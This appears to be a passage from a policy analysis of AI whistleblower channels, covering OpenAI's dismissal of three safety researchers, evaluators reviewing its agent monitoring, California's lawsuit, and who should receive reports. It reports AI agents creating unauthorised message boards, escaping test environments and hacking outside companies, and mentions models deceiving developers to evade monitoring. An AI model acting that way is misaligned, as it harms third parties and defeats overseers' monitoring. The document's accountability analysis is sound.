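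METR and Redwood had a second project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the company's system for monitoring its internal agents, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and OpenAI had someone accompany them on site. They agreed to publish only a broad summary and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. So OpenAI's staff had two authorised reasons to talk to METR, and the evaluators' terms differed between the two projects.

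### What each side says about the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 8 October the researchers gave their accounts on X and published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee.

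In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that nobody specified what he had said or when, or put anything in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

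Balesni said that on his exit call OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter to the oversight bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Both sides therefore seem to agree that he shared something, but they dispute whether it was still sensitive and whether he had permission.

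He had also been questioning OpenAI's treatment of evaluators. In a post that thezvi quotes, he later wrote that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, adds that she coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. Employees of AI companies used the word in their open letter that July.

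OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

### How to tell a breach from retaliation

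Several points fit OpenAI's account. An allegation about an executive's inbox would be an odd pretext for punishing contact with METR. OpenAI had also tolerated public criticism from at least one of the three. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI might break with METR, but it named METR among its assessors in November.

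It is also suspicious that OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of safety measures at once and, by Korbak's account, gave him no details he could answer. The public explanation, "mishandling sensitive information", could mean giving away the design of a model or sending a harmless document by the wrong route. thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not saying more. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 made many observers more willing to believe the researchers, but it is weak evidence about this case.

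Different records could settle each person's case. OpenAI's email logs should show whether Wang opened the executive's messages after she stopped needing them for work, and support requests would show whether she had asked to lose access. The dismissal would be hard to justify if she had asked and then stopped opening the inbox, but much easier to defend if she had kept reading private messages, even though the company should have closed the account.

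In Korbak's case, the best evidence is his correspondence with METR, read alongside the terms of the investigation and any instructions from his managers. METR presumably has its own copies of the correspondence, so OpenAI does not control all the evidence. In Balesni's case, an investigator would compare the original materials with the versions he shared and find out whether anyone had authorised him to decide what was sensitive.

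The timing would also help show whether the inquiry began with a routine security alert, which would support OpenAI, or with a manager's complaint about the researchers' advocacy, which would support the researchers. An investigator should also ask how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. If those employees only received warnings, the researchers may have committed a real breach and still have lost their jobs because of their views. Legal tests for retaliation vary in how they treat mixed motives.

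An external committee could have read these records in confidence. METR could have given its side without arguing in public with a company whose cooperation it needs, and OpenAI could have shown its evidence without publishing private messages or technical secrets. The researchers wrote to a board committee only after losing their jobs, and the replies that became public came from the company's spokespeople and the research leader.

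### What a written rule on contact would have settled

Korbak's job was to help an outside organisation understand confidential records, so he could not have worked out from a general ban on sharing sensitive information how much he was allowed to share. OpenAI says its policies were clear.

An example in METR's report shows how unclear the limits were. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, although events in that month were outside the agreed dates. METR included this in a footnote, which OpenAI left in despite having the right to redact non-public information. OpenAI published its own account of the May events the same day. A stricter manager might have treated what the researchers said as a breach.

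The three asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A useful rule would specify who may speak to each evaluation organisation, on what subjects, and who must approve documents before they leave the company. It would also need to cover reasonable questions outside the agreed scope, which an employee could send to a named person who must answer in writing within, say, a day. It should also set out what happens after a first mistake made in good faith.

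With such a rule, the dispute between OpenAI and Korbak would mainly have been about whether he followed it. Balesni would have known whether he could remove sensitive details himself or needed someone else to check. The rule would have made no difference to Wang, who needed the IT department to close an account.

The November agreements make it clear whether staff may talk, but a clear rule can still be a bad one. Mother Jones reported that the agreements do this by letting OpenAI choose whom some assessors speak to. Any rule on contact needs an exception that lets employees report danger or lawbreaking without a manager's approval.

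### The claimed effect on remaining staff

The researchers warned in their letter that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement. Wang wrote on X that anyone at the company who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, also predicted a chilling effect. She said the dismissals would undermine embedded evaluators, who depend on researchers feeling they can trust both them and the executives.

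These claims are plausible, but they come from people who have left. thezvi noted that current employees had not commented, which could mean that they were afraid or did not know what had happened. It would be more informative to compare how freely staff answered evaluators' questions, and how often they raised concerns internally, before and after October.

On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep a model paused until independent oversight existed. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but it does not reinstate anyone or compel OpenAI to release its evidence.

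### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident and others like it. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community. It is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

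OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

The suit could produce evidence about what staff noticed in May and June, because each side in a civil case can usually demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's lawyers will have reason to ask who knew about each incident and what they did about it. The suit is not an employment case, so a ruling would not decide whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers fairly.

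The suit may also be linked more directly to the dismissals. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) reported that the complaint accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. The Russian site is a weak source for a California court filing, and neither the Associated Press nor the Los Angeles Times mentioned the allegation in its report on the suit. If the complaint does include it, the three dismissals would be an obvious subject for questioning.

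Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. His office said OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents, and asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's staff and evaluators can therefore report to an outside office that is already investigating the company and has subpoena power. But the attorney general is also suing OpenAI, so an employee who only wants someone to check an ambiguous warning may find it daunting to go there first.

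## Deciding what may be reported

The OpenAI staff who saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May 2026 had probably not seen anyone break a law. A channel that accepted only reports of lawbreaking would have turned them away. Most of what staff and evaluators might want to report falls into four classes:

- a breach of law
- a false or missing statement to a regulator
- a breach of the developer's own published safety framework
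- a serious danger that breaks no rule

One event can belong to several classes. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a safety test is unlikely to know whether that was illegal, so the channel should let her describe what happened and have the recipient classify it.

### Lawbreaking and false statements

Reports of lawbreaking are the easiest for a developer to accept, but the channel's designer still has to decide which laws it covers. Senator Grassley's federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), covers violations of federal law connected with AI. It was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (2026) that state legislatures are writing AI rules faster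 than Congress. Under the bill as drafted, a researcher who reported a breach of California's AI safety law would have no federal protection.

A reporting channel has no reason to copy that gap. It can accept a breach of any law connected with developing, testing or using AI, and refer other matters, such as tax fraud, to the usual authorities. It also needs a minimum threshold of seriousness. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal civil servants, does not protect reports of trivial violations or of minor slips by someone doing their job conscientiously, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024).

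A false statement to a regulator is usually a breach of law too, but it is easier to investigate because someone can compare the statement with the company's records without first deciding how dangerous a model is. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban covers blog posts as well as filings, but not statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

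A company's failure to report an incident is harder to judge. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that escaped and broke into another company's servers might not qualify if nobody was hurt. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A reporter could therefore be right that someone outside should know about an incident, even if the company had no legal duty to report it.

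### When breaking a safety framework is illegal

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and controls the most serious risks from its models. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might not break any law. SB 53, enacted that September, changed this for the largest developers operating under California law.

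*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's reproduction of the law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue for. The law's whistleblower provisions protect eligible employees who report a violation of these rules. So when a large developer breaks its framework, it also breaks the law, and an eligible employee who reports the breach does not have to show that it put anyone in danger.

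SB 53 sets a catastrophic threshold for protecting reports of danger, but not for protecting reports that a developer violated the Act. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) overlook this in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above that threshold.

The rule applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a smaller company's framework remains a voluntary promise. The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer could break a public promise about privacy, for example, without violating SB 53. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address but largely lets the developer decide what to do about each, so a developer could promise only to "apply appropriate safeguards", which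 would be very hard to break.

Developers can also change their frameworks. They have 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it, so the public version may be out of date for a few weeks. An investigator should ask which version was in force on the day in question and request proof of when the company adopted it.

Federal law could change this again. A draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require the largest developers to publish frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for noncompliance. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A channel that explicitly lists framework breaches as reportable would still accept reports of them even if SB 53 were overridden.

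But accepting reports of danger only when the developer has broken its own policy would be a mistake. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that a law with this limit would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since staff at a company with a vague policy would have little to report. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework, but they can still write a weak one.

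### The case for a narrow channel and for a wide one

A narrow channel would accept reports of lawbreaking, false statements and perhaps framework breaches. Its main advantage is that the recipient can check a report against a written rule, which leaves less room to argue about whether it belongs there. Developers also find a narrow channel easier to accept, although narrowing a proposal does not win over every company. During SB 53's passage, legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but two industry groups still opposed it and three more would not support it without amendments.

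Safety is also a reason to keep the scope narrow. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Such a law could also protect someone who publicly released details that helped others reproduce a dangerous capability.

The argument for a wide channel is that some of the gravest risks from AI come from legal conduct. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company whose tests show that its model gives extremely effective help with making biological weapons once a user has tricked it into bypassing its safeguards. The company may break no law by releasing the model anyway. California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of lawbreaking, would then not cover an employee who told the government.

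In another of the institute's examples, the model gives expert guidance on conventional explosives and terrorist attacks, and the company lies about its test results. The institute was criticising an early draft of SB 53, which protected reports of danger only if the risk could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. The final law lowered the number of people to 50 but still limits the ways the harm can occur, and advice on conventional explosives is not one of them. To be protected, an employee might have to show that the company had also lied about following its framework.

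A wide scope seems better for a channel that leads to an external committee. The worry about secrets is mainly about who receives the information, so the designer can address it by restricting the recipients. Similarly, the institute suggests that if developers fear losing trade secrets, legislation could protect only reports made to a designated government office or hotline. People could still argue endlessly over what counts as dangerous, but that risk depends on how well the designer words the threshold.

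### The "substantial and specific danger" standard

The usual wording comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, considers how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how serious the consequences would be. The Congressional Research Service explains that likelihood and timing determine whether the danger is specific, and the consequences determine whether it is substantial. The Board has accepted reports about risks to a particular group, so the danger need not affect the whole public.

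Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade concerns the gravest possible harm, but it would probably fail the standard's specificity requirement because experts dispute the likelihood and the timing is vague. A report that internet-connected agents in one data centre have been running unmonitored since Tuesday would meet that requirement much better. The standard also excludes mere disagreements over policy, which would keep most research disputes out of the channel.

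Gitau and colleagues value the phrase because three decades of case law have clarified its meaning. But those cases came from government workplaces, and nobody can be sure how a court would estimate the likelihood of something an AI model has never done.

Legislators have added different conditions to similar words:

| Law or bill | Danger covered | Belief required | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
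| Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific, to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | None |
| Illinois whistleblower statute | Substantial and specific, to employees, public health or safety | Good-faith belief | None |
| California SB 53 | Specific and substantial, to public health or safety | Reasonable cause to believe | The danger must result from a catastrophic risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Substantial and specific, to public safety, public health or national security | Reasonable belief | The company must have failed to respond appropriately |

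The condition in the federal bill has caused the most argument. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a reporter would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could cite any response as a defence, even a cosmetic one. Since the bill does not define an appropriate response, they expect the courts to take years to settle what counts as one.

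The condition has some merit. Developers deliberately study dangerous abilities, so a report that a model can help with hacking is of little use if the company already knows and has contained the risk. The bill also protects reporters more than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because it covers anyone who reports conduct they "reasonably believe" is a violation. Good grounds for thinking the company's response inadequate should therefore be enough.

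A more serious problem is that the first person to notice a danger may have no response from the developer to criticise, because nobody else knows about it yet. A channel can avoid this by accepting any report of a substantial and specific danger and considering the developer's response only when deciding what to do about it.

The bill also covers any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, without requiring the reporter to show a wider danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security at OpenAI would fit this wording much more easily than a general danger test, which is a good reason to add such lapses to a channel's list of reportable concerns.

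### Reasonable belief

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they lack definitive proof or it turns out that nobody broke a rule. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the facts that the employee knew or could readily find out.

Evaluators especially need this standard because they see only part of a developer's systems. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor has recorded nothing from a group of agents for a week. A second monitor, which the evaluator has no permission to see, may have covered those agents. If so, the evaluator's report would be mistaken but reasonable, and an investigator with wider access could resolve it quickly. If the channel protected only accurate reports, the evaluator would have to stay silent or seek access that the agreement forbids.

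What an evaluator could "readily find out" depends on the access terms. METR's investigators at OpenAI, for example, could ask for more records but could not retrieve them themselves. An evaluator who finds a worrying gap in the evidence should normally ask the developer's contact about it and record the answer or refusal, unless asking would alert the person under suspicion.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would share in equivalent circumstances. Including expertise is useful because a specialist may see danger in a log that means nothing to a lawyer. But "would" is stricter than the "could" in the federal test. Two competent engineers may disagree about whether a test environment is secure, and a channel should protect the one who reports that it isn't.

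Good faith is a different test, which depends on whether the reporter is sincere. SB 53 uses both. Large developers must let eligible employees who believe in good faith that there is a violation or a qualifying danger report it anonymously inside the company, but the law forbids retaliation only if the employee had "reasonable cause". Someone with a sincere hunch could therefore report internally and find afterwards that the law did not protect them. A developer can close this gap by promising not to punish anyone for a good-faith report.

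### Duty speech

Duty speech means raising concerns as part of one's ordinary job. An employer can argue that a safety researcher who reported a fault was only doing their job and was not a whistleblower. Ganz and Koch note that US states do not consistently protect such speech, although safety researchers and evaluators raise concerns all the time.

Federal employment law imposes an additional burden of proof on employees whose principal job is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing", according to the statute as quoted by the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, wants to limit this burden to people with that specific task. In *OSC Amicus Briefs Argue Against Additional Burden in Whistleblower Cases* (2016), it argued that the rule should not apply to a purchasing officer or a teacher, even though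 many employees have a general duty to report wrongdoing. In *Farrington v. Department of Transportation*, an administrative judge applied the rule to an aviation safety inspector, who then challenged the decision.

The rule does not govern private AI companies, but an embedded evaluator's work can closely resemble an inspector's. An evaluator who only measures a model's abilities is not investigating wrongdoing, but one who checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, the first task on Dario Amodei's list, comes much closer to doing so. A similar rule in AI law would put the heaviest burden on the evaluators who do the most useful work.

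SB 53 takes nearly the opposite approach. Its special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would make little sense to deny them protection because they found a risk while doing that work, though the text does not explicitly mention duty speech.

A channel's rules should state that a report counts whether or not finding such faults is the reporter's job. Otherwise a company could cut off an evaluator over an unwelcome draft and say that the evaluator had never made a report. To avoid overwhelming the committee with routine findings, the developer can promise not to retaliate over any finding, while only serious or unresolved ones go to the committee.

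### An engineer who expects a test environment to fail

Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. The question also applies to Anthropic, which disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

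Suppose an engineer at a large developer learns on Monday that a test of AI models' hacking ability will begin on Friday. The models will run without their usual safeguards, in an environment that downloads software through a server connected to the internet. She believes they will find a way out of the environment, and she reports her concern the same day.

This is weak as a report of lawbreaking. A person who breaks into someone else's computer commits a crime, but the engineer would have to argue that the company would be responsible for something its model had not yet done. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers potential violations if they are "real and immediate". The Board reasoned that employees would otherwise have to report without protection, or wait for the violation and risk sharing the blame. The Act does not apply to a private company's engineer, but a reporting channel can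 adopt the same rule.

If the company has told California's Office of Emergency Services that its test environments are isolated, that statement may be false. The engineer may not know whether the company has said this, because its summaries to the office are confidential. Her report could still affect the company's legal position. Before Monday, the company might reasonably have believed what it wrote. If it repeats the assurance after reading her warning, it will find it harder to claim good faith.

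Whether the developer has breached its framework depends on what the framework promises. If it requires a security review before such tests and nobody did one, the breach has already happened and she can report it. If it forbids tests in connected environments, the breach won't happen until Friday. SB 53 protects a report that the developer "has violated" the law, which, read literally, excludes a violation an employee only expects.

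Her report fits best as a warning of danger. She can address all three of the Board's factors by explaining the likely route out, giving the date and describing what models with hacking skills might do to other companies' systems. Her position under SB 53 would still be uncertain. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control. But she would also need good grounds to foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and many break-ins would cause far less harm.

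Under the federal bill, her manager's response would also matter. If he added an alarm but left the connection open, the company could say that it had responded. A committee whose rules did not make his response a condition could directly consider whether the models could still get out.

Suppose the company closes the connection and the test passes without incident. Nobody can prove that the models would have escaped, and a hostile manager could call the warning a false alarm that delayed the work. The channel's rules should therefore say that people may report events they foresee, and that the committee will judge a report by what the reporter knew when she made it.

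### What to leave out or handle separately

Personal grievances about pay, promotion or a difficult manager belong with human resources or an employment lawyer, but the channel should accept complaints of retaliation for an earlier report. It should also accept sound concerns whatever the reporter's motives, since people who notice misconduct are sometimes also angry with their employer.

Some cases combine a personnel dispute with a safety concern. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee and that the decision had nothing to do with her concerns. She denies the discrimination. In such cases, the committee should examine the safety concern whatever the outcome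 of the personnel allegation, because otherwise a complaint about the reporter could end an inquiry into the product.

Legally privileged papers, mainly confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, need separate handling. Privilege protects these communications but not the facts they discuss. An employee who knows that a team falsified a test can report the falsification without attaching the lawyer's memo about it. If the memo seems important, the reporter can say that it exists and let the committee's lawyer decide what to do. That lawyer should also be able to challenge a claim of privilege, because a company could otherwise try to hide ordinary records by copying a lawyer into every email.

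Technical details can be dangerous to disclose, such as a working method for escaping a test environment or a model's instructions for making a pathogen. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can usually publish general information about risks, but that anyone disclosing a specific vulnerability should first warn the people able to fix it. As a similar precaution, SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider public safety, cybersecurity and national security before passing the reports on.

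The first report should identify the danger, the affected system and the location of the evidence, but leave out the working method. The engineer could name the server and say that it offers a way out, without including code that exploits it. A technical specialist could then examine the details on a secure system.

Staff and evaluators should be able to report on a subject even when its details are sensitive. The Whistleblower Protection Act generally protects disclosures to anyone, including journalists, but if the law requires employees to keep the information secret, the Act protects only disclosures to certain officials. A reporting channel can likewise send the most dangerous material to fewer people.

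## Choosing who receives the report

An engineer who expects a test environment to fail on Friday needs a recipient who can postpone the test by Thursday. An evaluator who finds that the company misled a regulator last spring can wait longer, but needs a recipient whom the company cannot pressure. Few people can do both jobs well, because anyone able to stop a test at a day's notice usually works for the company, and outsiders usually have to ask the company for the evidence.

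### Tests for any recipient

The recipient's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can remove its members. Removal probably matters most, because a member chosen by the company can still defy it if the company cannot dismiss them.

A recipient also needs the power to obtain documents, make the developer answer questions, and stop a release or a test. It needs enough technical competence to tell an alarming log from an ordinary one, sometimes within hours. And it needs secure storage, because details of an unpatched flaw are easier to steal from committee members' own laptops than from the developer's network.

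### How the possible recipients compare

Reporting to a senior safety officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is the fastest option. The officer can read the logs the same day and knows what they mean, and sharing them with the officer creates no new security risk. But the developer appoints, pays and can dismiss the officer. Charnock and colleagues add that such a person may have reasons to downplay difficult findings, or may lack the authority to get them acted on when the remedy is expensive. The engineer should probably start with the officer, but the evaluator whose case involves a misled regulator should not, because the officer may have drafted the misleading statement.

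A board committee can overrule the officer. Its directors can demand documents from management, question the chief executive and, if the board has given them the authority, stop a release. They already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. But most directors are part-time and few have trained a model, so they rely on staff to explain the evidence. Those staff may belong to the team under suspicion.

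An embedded evaluator can also go to the leaders of the evaluation organisation, who will understand the evidence and can threaten to withdraw the team or to say publicly that the developer would not answer. They cannot obtain anything that the agreement doesn't provide for, and they have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, as METR has acknowledged. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who are not embedded should periodically review the embedded team's findings, to counter the closeness that grows over months in the same office. Those reviewers could also give a second opinion on a worrying discovery. But the same paper also calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation by their own organisation, so its leaders should not be able to veto what goes further.

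An external committee is independent by definition, and whoever sets it up can choose members for their expertise. Few people have that expertise, and many of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude every evaluator with past connections to a developer, and they prefer to have people disclose and manage conflicts of interest. The same approach probably suits committee members. The committee's main weakness is its lack of power, because it has only what the reporter brings unless the developer has agreed in advance to hand over records and reply by a deadline.

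A government body may have powers that private committees lack, such as issuing subpoenas, though these vary by agency. Its officials don't owe their jobs to the developer, but they answer to politicians. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to reviewing advanced models because of the groups' perceived ideology. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. An evaluator from one of these groups might reasonably wonder how such officials would receive a complaint.

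An independent advice service helps someone decide whether a worry is worth reporting, and to whom, but it has no power over the developer. It can usually give this advice without hearing trade secrets, because the caller can describe the problem in general terms.

| Recipient | Who appoints, pays and can remove it | Power over the developer | Technical competence | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
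| Senior safety officer | The developer | Immediate access to records; may be able to stop a test | High | Stay inside the company |
| Board committee | The board or those who elect it | Can question management; may be able to stop a release | Varies, often low | Stay inside the company |
| Evaluation organisation's leadership | The organisation, though some developers pay it | Only what the agreement gives, plus publicity and withdrawal | High | Limited by the agreement |
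| External committee | Someone other than the developer | Only what the developer has agreed to | Depends on who is chosen | Needs its own secure system |
| Government body | The state | Potentially the greatest, depending on the agency | Uneven | Can be strong, depending on the agency |
| Independent advice service | Its own funders and managers | None | Depends on its advisers | Should not need them |

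### Moving a concern from one recipient to the next

No recipient passes every test, so a channel needs several recipients and a rule for moving reports between them. Charnock and colleagues consider four arrangements. The lightest has no formal escalation procedure, which seems to have been the case in METR's pilot at Anthropic. Anthropic still fixed one bug, which had left some agents' calls unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR identified it. That is encouraging, but a company that volunteers for the first assessment of its kind is probably keener than most to fix the problems found. METR's public report describes no process that would have applied if Anthropic had declined to fix the bug.

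Under another arrangement, evaluators must give their findings to a named senior employee, who is formally accountable for the response. A stronger version adds an oversight body, such as the board, for significant or unresolved concerns. The strongest version adds a government agency, to which the evaluator could send a tailored and largely unredacted report about, for example, a possible violation of law or an imminent threat to safety. The agreement could specify in advance which agency would receive the report and what the evaluator would still have to redact.

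Charnock and colleagues recommend arranging these recipients in tiers, starting with the senior employee and the oversight body. They would add government later because they expect external escalation to be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary.

They do not specify when a concern is serious or unresolved enough to escalate. They acknowledge that this may be difficult to define, and in a footnote they call the criteria an important design question that they do not examine. They add in another footnote that evaluators who visit only periodically may not know until the next visit whether the developer has fixed anything.

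The word "unresolved" is more troublesome than it seems. OpenAI's on-call staff answered the June 2026 alert about the message board by advising that the evaluation could continue. Most definitions would count that concern as resolved, even though the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

A developer could get most of the way with four triggers. The reporter may escalate if:

- the recipient has not replied in writing by an agreed deadline
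- the recipient has replied, but the reporter still reasonably believes that the danger or violation remains
- the recipient took part in the conduct, approved it or would be harmed by its exposure
- the harm could occur before the recipient is likely to act

The deadline should depend on the danger. A few hours would be right for the engineer's warning, while two weeks might be enough for a false statement that has been on file since spring. A reporter should also be able to skip a level when time is short or when the recipient is implicated, because a tiered system would otherwise force people to warn the person they suspect.

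### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has strong oversight powers. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI Group. Its powers appear in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) when it restructured in October 2025.

Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee also has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and the board's committees, and receives all the information the board regularly receives. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

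The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had caused delays many other times. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found the testimony encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

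Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair in September 2024, when Altman left the committee. Fortune (2024) named the other members as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Fortune (2025) still described a panel of four in November 2025. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so there are now five members if the others have all stayed. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he recuses himself there from all matters involving OpenAI. Kolter and Christiano give the committee more technical knowledge than most board committees have.

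The committee is still not external. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, including D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who would be judging decisions of a company they help to direct. Altman is also a Foundation director. Regulators tried to reduce the overlap by requiring at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano, a non-voting observer on that board, appears to be the second.

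The Foundation also owns a large share of the company, 26% at the time of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, so bad news about OpenAI makes the Foundation poorer. The company's charter must direct committee members to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions and to disregard stockholders' financial interests. Few boards have such a rule, and it would help a member who wanted to stop a release. But outsiders can't easily tell which interests a director considered.

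The more practical problem is staffing. The committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. It also could not establish whether anyone told the committee about earlier containment failures before the attack on Hugging Face. The engineer's warning would be of little use if nobody working for the committee read it before Friday.

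Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee needs to publish something about the reports it receives, since otherwise outsiders couldn't tell whether it had investigated a report carefully or ignored it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

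Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of the company, but much less involved in its daily decisions. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

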